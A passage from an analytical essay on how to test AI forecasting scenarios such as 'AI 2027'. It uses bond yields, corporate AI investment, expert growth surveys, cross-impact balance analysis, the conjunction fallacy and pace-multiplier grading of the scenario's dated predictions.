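A 10% chance of the most extreme outcome imaginable would therefore raise the 30-year rate by less than half a percentage point, a change that ordinary events can easily hide. The rate rose by two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks were much more likely causes than AI. It has since risen by another 1.1 points, which matches their prediction for a 20% chance by 2043, but nobody could tell from the rate alone whether AI contributed.

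The value of *γ* is also uncertain. Estimates usually run from about 0.5 to 5, so if investors were certain of 15% growth, the real rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 76%. Even 8.5% is far above 2.7%. The check is good evidence that bond investors don't consider explosive growth likely, but it can't distinguish investors who give it a 5% chance from those who have never thought about it.

### Could investors be wrong?

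If long-term rates are too low, investors should be able to profit by betting against long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of inflation-linked bonds by about 60%, so someone who had bet against the fund would gain. They also give examples of accurate market forecasts. In 1954, after America announced its hydrogen bomb tests, the shares of lithium producers rose 461%, though the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

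But the lithium traders were betting on a few companies and could spend their winnings. A bet on transformative AI pays only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If they do so only when everyone is about to become extremely rich or die, the winnings come too late. Interest rates might also fall first for an unrelated reason, forcing the investor to give up at a loss. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, objected that no firm pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. I find this objection fairly strong, because market prices are good evidence on a question only when somebody can make money from the answer.

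Bond investors seem to notice AI, though. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies American government bonds around 30 releases of new models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier.

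So good news about AI lowered yields, the opposite of what the simple formula predicts. If the formula is taken literally, with *γ* at 2, the average release reduced expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduced the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi still find that yields fell when they leave out any one, two or three releases, but the size of the fall is harder to believe. If every release had permanently lowered yields by a tenth of a point, the 30 releases together would have lowered them by three points, yet the 30-year real yield went up. Either the falls faded or something else raised yields by more than three points.

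*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) instead groups the releases by whether anyone can download the model. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of downloadable ones. An explanation that treats all AI progress alike can't account for this difference.

### How faster growth could lower interest rates

People decide how much to save according to how much they will need the money, which depends on more than their average future income. When growth is uncertain, the formula of Chow and colleagues becomes

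*r* = *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*V*

where *V* is the variance of growth. Suppose AI has an even chance of tripling a household's consumption over ten years or cutting it by 40%. On average, consumption rises by 80%. If *γ* is 1, a dollar in ten years is worth (½ × 1/3) + (½ × 1/0.6) = 1 times as much to the household as a dollar today, so it saves as if it expected no growth at all. If *γ* is 2, the future dollar is worth 44% more than today's, and the household will save even at a negative interest rate.

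In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, the gains from AI go mostly to people who own risky assets, while those who rely on safe bonds expect to consume less. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), rates rose because households raced to accumulate wealth before AI arrived. Chow and colleagues had considered inequality and thought it mattered less, since rich people's wishes count for more in financial markets and growth of 30% could hardly leave most of the economy behind.

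The economists Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that falling yields need not mean lower growth expectations. Faster growth would make US government debt easier to repay, so investors might accept a lower yield on its bonds. Wachter and Wachter calculate that an extra two percentage points of annual growth for 30 years would leave debt at about 65% of GDP instead of 120%. They think this could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, enough to hide the effect of a small chance of transformative AI.

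Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this point. If AI leads to valuable new products, money may remain just as useful no matter how rich people become. For example, someone who expects a treatment that adds 30 healthy years to life has a good reason to save for it.

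Most of these arguments apply only to growth. If people expect to die, new products and government finances give them no reason to save. Low interest rates are therefore stronger evidence against the ending of *AI 2027* in which nearly everyone dies than against the one in which people survive and grow rich, but only if investors have considered such outcomes.

### What investment and share prices imply

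Jessica Wachter, a finance professor, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, ask how much more productive AI must have become for large technology companies' investment to break even. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect them to invest about $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027.

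In their model, companies want capital in proportion to its productivity. The five companies started with about $620 billion of it, and a quarter wears out each year. If productivity rises *x*-fold, they must replace a year's wear, expand their capital to *x* times its old level, and then replace wear on the larger amount for three more years. Total investment from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, so

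620 × (0.25 + (*x* − 1) + 0.75*x*) = 2,452

which gives an *x* of about 2.7. Because AI is still a small part of the economy, this jump adds only about 5% to American GDP by 2030.

The bigger numbers come from possible further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of such a jump in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Gain in GDP from AI | AI's share of the economy |
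|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The 50% is an assumption meant to represent maximum uncertainty. Investment data suggest how large a jump companies are already planning for, but we can't use them to determine the probability of the next two jumps. The model allows for a gain of 58%, but the data therefore don't show that investors see such a gain as possible.

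For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter use share prices. A share's dividend yield is roughly the return that investors require minus the growth they expect in dividends. The dividend yield of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06%. If investors require about 8% (the 2.7% bond yield plus 5% for risk), they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter treat this as the growth rate of the AI sector, which would eventually dominate the economy. From it they infer a 4% chance of another jump each year.

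That 7% depends heavily on the required return. If investors required only 6%, the implied growth rate would be 5%. Companies also pay shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out. If total payments came to 3% of share prices, the same method with the original required return would also give 5%.

The investment may be a mistake. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecom companies overbuilt fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s, and that the five companies may all be building data centres for the same customers. If so, the spending would show that each company hopes to win those customers, but the companies couldn't all succeed.

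### Why two market checks can disagree

On a simple reading, low bond yields mean that investors doubt AI will transform the economy, and huge investments mean that companies believe it will. Both readings could be accurate, since the people running technology companies don't set bond prices. But a single belief can also produce both low yields and huge investments.

Suppose every investor sees a 10% chance that AI will triple total consumption within ten years and multiply an AI company's profits by 30, and a 90% chance that nothing will change. With *γ* at 1, a dollar is worth a third as much after the boom. The company's future profits are worth 0.9 + (0.1 × 30 / 3) = 1.9 times as much as they would be without AI, so its share price should nearly double. A ten-year bond is worth 0.9 + (0.1 / 3) = 0.93 times as much, which raises its yield by only 0.7 percentage points.

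An unlikely boom has a much larger effect on the shares of companies that would profit from it than on bonds. Wachter and Wachter's model gives the same result. Its long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because the growth comes in rare jumps and people still want savings in case no jump arrives. Share prices are also an imperfect guide, since faster growth can raise the interest rates that investors use to discount profits, and extinction would make shares worthless.

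A forecaster who considers 15% growth nearly certain needs to explain why long-term real yields are below 3%. Someone who gives it only a 10% chance has much less to explain and can point to AI investment as modest support.

### What five groups of forecasters expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of interpreting prices by asking people directly. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and the general public.

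Participants forecast US economic growth, employment and other measures for 2030 and 2050. They also gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and repeated their economic forecasts assuming each scenario in turn. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, completes years of research in months or days, and can control robots that help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person, but participants could still expect companies to adopt the AI slowly.

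The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expected 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expected growth of about 4%, and the economists 3.5%. In that case, they also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They expected AI to cause about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

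The economists who made these forecasts do not expect AI to stall. On average, they gave moderate or rapid progress by 2030 a 61% chance, and rapid progress alone 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. That 14% is a substantial chance for the kind of technology described in a scenario like *AI 2027*, although that scenario has it arriving about three years earlier.

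The researchers also checked the answers for coherence and tested how much their results depended on those checks. To be coherent, a person's average forecast must equal the average of their forecasts for each kind of progress, weighted by probability, though group medians don't have to add up exactly. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects it to bring 3.5% growth must expect growth to average 2.3% otherwise to reach 2.5% overall, which is reasonable. Someone else who expected 15% growth from rapid progress and the same 2.3% otherwise would be equally coherent with an overall average of 4.1%. Coherence checks can catch careless answers, but they don't show which of these two people understands the economy better.

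The growth model of Korinek and colleagues gives the 15% for 2030 in its extreme scenario, even without advances in robotics. The gap is partly about speed. Twenty years of growth at 3.5% instead of 2% would make the economy 34% larger, close to the 32% gain by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Economists who expect 3.5% may therefore expect a similar total gain, but over two decades instead of less than four years. The model also assumes wide use of AI and plentiful capital, while the survey let participants doubt both.

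### What the experts disagree about

Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth seem to depend mostly on how capable their authors expect AI to become. In 12 of the 14 forecasts that Cunningham compares, AI adds less than three percentage points a year to growth. In the other two, it adds 18 and 30 points, and both of those forecasts come from models in which AI can eventually do all work. Karger and colleagues credit Cunningham with the clearest statement of the view that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

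Their own survey suggests the opposite. More of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different economic forecasts for the same AI progress than from different probabilities of that progress.

For example, suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. Ann gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 3% growth, so her average forecast is 2.1%. Ben gives it a 40% chance and thinks it would bring 12% growth, so his is 6%. If Ann adopted only Ben's probability, her forecast would rise to 2.4%. If she adopted only his view of the effects, it would rise to 3%. Persuading her that AI will progress quickly would change her forecast little as long as she thinks even very capable AI would barely affect growth.

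The survey is a better test of Cunningham's view than a comparison of published models, because its participants all had to assume the same AI. It still doesn't completely separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about economic effects. The rapid scenario describes AI in 2030, but some forecasts are for 2050. One participant may expect AI that surpasses people in 2030 to keep improving itself for another 20 years, while another expects it to level off. Their 2050 forecasts would differ because they disagree about AI progress, but the calculation would count this as disagreement about economic effects.

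The survey also found more disagreement within groups than between them, so "economists against AI specialists" is a poor description of the dispute. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* attributes the split mainly to different views about bottlenecks, and two economists could disagree about those as easily as an economist and an engineer. Evidence of faster AI progress therefore won't settle the argument about growth. A scenario's author also has to convince readers that companies could put the new systems to work quickly.

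### Agreement without a precedent

The five groups may have all arrived at 2.5% in the same way, in which case their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The economists cited historical base rates among their reasons for expecting growth to stay near its trend. People who start from the same record and adjust slightly from it will agree with one another whether or not that record is the right reference class. Surveying a thousand more of them would make the median more precise, but it would not test whether they had chosen the right reference class.

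Expertise is also harder to establish here than in most surveys. Earlier forecasts of AI progress can be compared with what happened, but nobody has a record of predicting what happens to an economy after machines surpass people at most tasks. Economists know how slowly factories adopted electricity, and engineers know how AI systems improve. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant, but neither group has seen the two processes combined.

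The economists' answers became much more spread out when they had to assume rapid progress. Their close agreement on the overall forecast is therefore weak evidence of how confident they would be if AI surpassed people. A checker should pay more attention to that spread, and to the reasons behind the answers, than to the median. An expert who reasons that growth has always been about 2% is repeating the historical trend, which adds nothing to a comparison with that trend. But the claim that power stations take years to build can be verified separately, and it would count against a fast scenario even if only one expert had thought of it.

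Bond investors may rely on the same history as forecasters. If they do, a critic who cites both a real yield of 2.7% and a median forecast of 2.5% growth against a scenario is counting some of the evidence twice.

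## Checking the story for consistency and for too many steps

Growth records, bond prices and expert surveys all depend partly on the same history. A reader can also check a scenario without trend data, by asking whether its parts fit together and how many separate things have to happen for it to come true. Adding detail to a scenario makes contradictions easier to find, but it also makes the scenario less likely.

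### Cross-impact balances

The best-developed formal check of consistency is cross-impact balance analysis, or CIB. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 for a study of European electricity markets and published it in 2006. He doubts that people can check consistency by intuition. He notes in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023) that ten factors can influence one another in 90 ways, about half of which usually matter. If each factor has three possible states, there are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, combinations. Psychologists think people can reliably keep track of about seven interacting things at once, and probably fewer.

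The analyst first lists the factors and gives each a few mutually exclusive states. For every pair of factors, the analyst or a panel of experts scores how strongly each state of one favours or hinders each state of the other, typically from −3 to +3. To test a combination of states, one per factor, the analyst adds up the scores that every possible state receives from the chosen states of the other factors. The combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than its chosen one.

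Suppose an AI scenario has three factors with two states each. AI research is either automated or not, the United States and China are either racing or bound by a treaty that stops such research, and working technology to verify a treaty either exists or doesn't. The scores below are illustrative guesses. A positive score counts in favour of the state named at the top of the column, and the opposite state gets the same score with its sign reversed.

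| If this is the case | Automated research | Race | Working verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research is automated | – | +2 | 0 |
| Research is not automated | – | −1 | 0 |
| The countries are racing | +2 | – | −2 |
| The countries have a treaty | −3 | – | +2 |
| Verification works | 0 | −3 | – |
| Verification is lacking | 0 | +2 | – |

Take a treaty with no automated research and no verification. The absence of automated research favours a treaty by 1, but the lack of verification favours a race by 2. A race therefore has a total of +1 and a treaty −1, so the other two factors push the countries out of the treaty. The same sums for all eight combinations give these results:

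| AI research | Relations | Verification | Factors pushed out of their state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Race | Working | Relations, verification |
| Automated | Race | Lacking | None |
| Automated | Treaty | Working | Research |
| Automated | Treaty | Lacking | All three |
| Not automated | Race | Working | All three |
| Not automated | Race | Lacking | Research |
| Not automated | Treaty | Working | None |
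| Not automated | Treaty | Lacking | Relations, verification |

Two of the eight combinations are consistent. In larger studies the method usually discards a much higher share. Weimer-Jehle's teaching example, an imaginary country with six factors, has 486 combinations, of which ten are consistent.

The combination of a race, no automated research and no verification fails the test, although it is roughly the world of 2026. A failing combination is therefore unstable, but it can still exist for a while. Most of a trend-breaking scenario takes place while things are changing, so CIB is better suited to checking the world in which the story ends than the months it takes to get there.

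The result also depends on the scores. Someone who thinks secrecy and export controls would slow research more than government money would speed it up might change the effect of a race on automated research from +2 to −1. Automated research then appears in no consistent combination, and a race without it becomes stable, so changing one debatable score rules out the whole trend break. The example also has no factor for whether engineers are able to automate AI research, which would surely matter more than diplomacy.

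One limit Weimer-Jehle lists is that the method studies "mental models of reality" rather than reality. He also explains how to apply the method to a finished story written by intuition. A critic could do this with *AI 2027* by extracting its main factors and scoring their effects on one another. If its writers supplied the scores, the story would probably pass, because the scores would reflect the same beliefs they wrote it with. Scores from people who had not read it would be a harder test.

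### How two institutions built their AI scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used a method related to CIB but simpler. It looks for states that can't go together but doesn't add up influences. The team began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

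The team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent with each other. Excluding one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128, and excluding one triplet removes 64. The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, drafted a story for each, and revised them after comments from about 20 experts. The drafts had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the final set includes both endings.

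Some of the exclusions are open to dispute. In a single sentence, the centre ruled out 128 possible futures in which an arms race occurs without automated AI research. It reasoned that without such automation, governments would not see AI as urgent enough to race. But governments can start a race because of something they only expect to happen. The United States began its atomic bomb project partly because it feared a German bomb, which Germany never built.

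Another rule excludes a world with no international agreement in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leader is American, but both can be true if the leader is Chinese, because an American company that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The rule therefore excludes a large Chinese lead, which may be unlikely but isn't inconsistent. Readers can find such problems only because the centre published its rules, which few scenario writers do.

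The centre also dropped some combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. It left out scenarios in which powerful downloadable models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, and said that low likelihood was not the reason. So a scenario's absence from the final set is not evidence against it.

More than 70 experts contributed to GO-Science's original scenarios, which it narrowed from 32 combinations to five. For the 2026 update, it separated job losses from adoption, since companies can use AI widely without replacing many people. This gave six factors, each on a five-point scale, and 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The new scenarios generally assume that more capable AI gets used more, though GO-Science concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if laws, habits or limited access held companies back. That is close to the future Yudkowsky described, in which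 growth stays ordinary until the end. The assumption makes the set of scenarios more coherent, but it leaves out a future that some people take seriously.

Similar scenarios from different organisations can also mislead if they weren't developed independently. The Centre for Future Generations' take-off scenario is broadly similar to *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo and Lifland were among its experts, and it used *AI 2027*'s forecasts as a guide to how much computing power would be available. Agreement between two organisations that had never exchanged drafts would be better evidence.

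### What happens next, and who would object

GO-Science's scenarios leave out any response by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against them. That makes sense for this purpose, but people would respond in a real crisis. If AI threatens everyone's job or safety in a story and nobody in power acts, the story needs a reason why.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) turns this into a method, designed for policy proposals. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and should keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. Equilibrium here means that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. Both questions work equally well on a scenario that doesn't recommend a policy.

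Asking what happens next exposes goals that the writer hasn't thought through. For example, a story that ends with America beating China to AGI doesn't explain why winning matters. The group quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on this plan. Suppose America wins by a year and China starts a crash programme to catch up. Does America sabotage the programme, sell China the technology, or just enjoy a year of fast growth?

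Writing a plan out in detail can also expose contradictions. In one of its stories, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. Then it realised that neither country could be confident that the other was keeping the agreement, because much of the necessary verification technology didn't exist. So the group added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop that technology.

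A related problem with equilibrium is that countries that would otherwise be racing will probably look for ways out of a treaty. Suppose a country gains 5 units of benefit if both sides keep the treaty, 8 if it cheats without being caught, and 2 if the other side catches it and the treaty collapses. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, cheating is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 8 − 6*p* on average, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is below one half. With these numbers, both countries would cheat unless verification caught cheats at least half the time, so a story with a lasting treaty and poor verification needs some other reason for them to comply.

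One reader of the post objected that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim, and that an insult on television could change American policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. The group accepts that actors may misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, but wants the writer to state the reason. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the test. If a story depends on the decisions of two or three people, knowing their characters well may be more useful than analyzing national interests. The group also runs exercises in which each participant plays a government or company, which at least prevents one author from deciding what everyone does.

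Equilibrium doesn't identify a single future, either. In the three-factor example, both the race and the treaty are stable once they exist, and the scores don't determine which comes about. That depends on timing, such as whether verification works before research is automated.

### Why detail persuades

The verification programme makes the story about the treaty better, but whether it makes the story more probable depends on what the story is compared with. Suppose the programme has a 40% chance of success, and the chance of a treaty is 50% if the programme succeeds and 5% if it doesn't.

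| What the story includes | Probability |
|---|---|
| A treaty without working verification | 0.6 × 5% = 3% |
| A treaty with working verification | 0.4 × 50% = 20% |
| A treaty, with or without verification | 23% |

The repaired story, in which the countries sign a treaty with verification, is far more likely than one in which they sign without it. But it is still less likely than the statement that they will sign a treaty, because that statement covers both cases and a combination of events can't be more probable than any one of its parts.

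People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 students a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a strong interest in social justice. They asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

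Some psychologists have blamed the error on wording, since "probable" can mean something like "believable" in everyday speech. However, Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a game that never mentioned probability. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money bet on the longer one, presumably because the extra green made it look more typical of the die.

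Professional forecasters made the error too. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, about events in 1983. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and others estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (the geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together.

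No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Readers of scenarios are usually in the same position, because they see a detailed story with no bare version to compare it with.

Much of a scenario's persuasiveness seems to come from the causal links between its events. In another of the experiments, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age belonged to a different man and so could not help explain the heart attack. A well-written scenario consists almost entirely of causes and effects, and Tversky and Kahneman warned that relying mainly on scenarios to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading".

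Ease of imagination has a similar effect. Kahneman and Tversky, in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often judge how likely an outcome is by imagining a story and noticing how easily it leads there. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did.

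Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 experiment, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a fictional disease. Students who pictured familiar symptoms, such as headaches, afterwards thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who pictured obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. People may therefore underestimate the probability of a strange future until they read a vivid account of it, and then overestimate it.

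The AI Futures Project accepts that writing a scenario can make its authors overconfident, and considers anchoring on a single story perhaps the biggest risk. Anchoring means that someone's first estimate pulls their later ones towards it. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring is more likely when planners work from only one scenario.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the conjunction error less often when they think about numbers of cases. A reader can imagine a thousand possible futures and ask how many include a treaty, then how many of those also include a successful verification programme. Counting this way makes it much harder to make the second number larger than the first.

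### Ten steps at 90%

The usual argument against a long story is that it can be improbable even if no single step looks doubtful, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% each, it is about 11%.

The calculation is correct, but its result depends on how the critic divides the story. Someone who splits each step in two and still gives every step 90% gets 0.9²⁰, or 12%, for the same events. To keep the total the same, each of the twenty smaller steps would need a chance of about 95%. People seldom adjust their estimates that carefully, so a long enough list of steps can make almost any story look very unlikely.

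Steps are also rarely independent. Suppose AI research has an even chance of turning out to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of the ten steps has a 98% chance, and if it is hard, each has an 82% chance. Every step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is

½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.82¹⁰ = 48%

The chance of the whole story could be as high as 90%, if one cause decided all ten steps together. Dependence between steps can also make a story less likely. Fast progress might make the next technical step more likely but also provoke a public backlash that stops the project. In the extreme case, each step fails in a different tenth of all futures, so all ten never happen in the same future. If we know only that each step has a 90% chance, the chance of the whole story could therefore be anywhere from zero to 90%.

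A better calculation uses the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. For the superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027*, for example, this is the probability that one is developed in a world that already has superhuman coders. Nobody has experience of such a world, so the difficulty that Nordmann raised returns, but the critic and the defender will at least be arguing about the same number.

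The argument from many steps also holds only if there is just one way to reach the outcome. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people who judge by scenarios tend to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A reader can therefore overestimate how likely a particular story is and underestimate how likely its outcome is.

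Defenders of a scenario can misuse this too, because routes often share a step. Suppose all five routes require automated AI research, which has a 50% chance, and each then has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%. Adding more routes that depend on the same step could never raise it above 50%. The steps shared by every route therefore deserve most of the critic's attention.

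### From one story to a class of futures

Every detailed scenario is improbable, including one that follows the trend. A story in which output grows by 1.8% to 2.2% in each of the next ten years, with no recession, war or financial crisis, would probably be wrong in at least one detail. It is unfair to compare the probability of one detailed AI scenario, out of many possible ones, with that of "things carry on as usual", which covers a whole class of futures.

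Suppose there are a thousand equally likely detailed futures, and 200 of them contain an explosive break. Any particular story has a 0.1% chance, whether or not it contains a break, while the chance of a break is 20%. We therefore can't infer how likely a break is from the low probability of one story that contains it, except that the break must be at least as likely as the story.

To compare classes, a reader has to decide which details matter. In *AI 2027*, the whistleblower and the month of the leak could change without affecting the story's remarkable claim that automated research will begin soon and lead to superintelligence within about a year. The AI Futures Project admits that a scenario doesn't by itself show which details are essential or which ones its authors are confident about, and recommends footnotes and supplements to make this clear.

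The size and date of the break must also stay fixed when defining the class of scenarios. Otherwise, if a critic finds a flaw in a story about 2027, the defender can retreat to the claim that AI will change the economy a great deal at some point. That claim is much more probable, but it doesn't support conclusions that depend on the break coming soon. It is fairest to define the class before arguing about the story.

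A consistent story shows that its class has at least one member that the reader can't rule out by reasoning alone. It doesn't show how many others there are or how likely the class is as a whole, which depends on the evidence about research feedback, investment and other factors. A contradiction rules out only the story that contains it, unless every other story in the class has the same problem. So readers who find a contradiction should try to repair the story and see what the repair requires. If the story lacks a verification programme, for example, adding one takes a single extra event. If every repair requires another unlikely event, the whole class begins to look improbable.

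## Grading a scenario as events arrive

*AI 2027* is fairly easy to compare with events because so many of its predictions are numbers with dates. Its writers graded it in February and August 2026, and both times found that events were behind the scenario's schedule. In November, after outside researchers had studied one AI company from the inside, they concluded that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of schedule.

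### Right events, wrong speed

Marking each prediction right or wrong would be harsh on a story that gets the events right but has them happen too soon. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) therefore uses a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. For a quantity that grows exponentially, this is

pace multiplier = ln(actual growth factor) / ln(predicted growth factor)

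with both factors covering the same period. If a story has something growing eightfold in a year and it grows only fourfold, the multiplier is ln 4 / ln 8, or 0.67, because the quantity has doubled twice instead of three times.

The multiplier also gives new dates for later events in the story. If the pace stays at *m*, an event placed *t* months after publication will happen after *t*/*m* months. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, spans 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At a pace of 0.65, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

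That 0.65 was the overall grade in February. Individual predictions did better or worse.

| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

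The coding score had started at 72%, so the best model gained 2.5 points of the 13 that the story predicted. Most of the story's descriptions held up better than its numbers. For example, AI agents appeared that could book a trip but struggled to attract many users, as the story had described. The group admitted that some of the descriptions were easy to get right, including a long passage about how companies train their models that was already true at publication.

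A pace multiplier has a weakness as a test: a defender can describe almost any result as a delay, whether progress runs at 65% or 30% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project first asks whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it sets no pace below which the scenario would count as failed. A critic could reasonably ask it to set one in advance.

### Same events, different grades

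The 65% depends on how the group averaged. It had 15 numerical predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging within each category and then across categories gave a pace of 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because it didn't want computing power to count for nearly half the grade.

An invented example gives almost the same gap. Suppose the seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace, and the other eight, in four categories of two, are all at 0.55 of the predicted pace. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.55) / 15 = 0.76, and the average over categories is (1 + 4 × 0.55) / 5 = 0.64. The group's choice seems sensible, since computing power is an input and the scenario is about what AI can do, but nobody had fixed the weights before the results came in.

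The grade depends just as much on which prediction is used. Time horizons for coding grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the group's widely shared graph, which contained an error. Progress was therefore slightly faster than *AI 2027* predicted by the first comparison and much slower by the second.

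The graders had no agreed measurement of the uplift from AI in software research and relied on their own estimates. By early 2026 they had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the start of the story, a year earlier. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story. The prediction fell behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point.

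In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the grade to roughly 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Part of the rise may be because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the coding test prediction that had gone so badly, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the two grades are not directly comparable.

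The August grading also found clear misses. In the scenario, China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, which didn't seem to have happened. The worst numerical error was in the public prominence of AI, where survey results had hardly changed. The group wondered whether it had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. It may well have, but people rarely look for a better measure when a prediction succeeds.

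The people who wrote the scenario assigned all these grades. They published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet and, to their credit, gave themselves a worse grade than the available data would have allowed. But they also decided which sentences counted as predictions and what would fulfill them. One reader asked how the group could grade the size of the leading company's advantage without naming the leader. An outside grader working from a list of predictions fixed in April 2025 would settle such questions better.

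### Looking for a break from the inside

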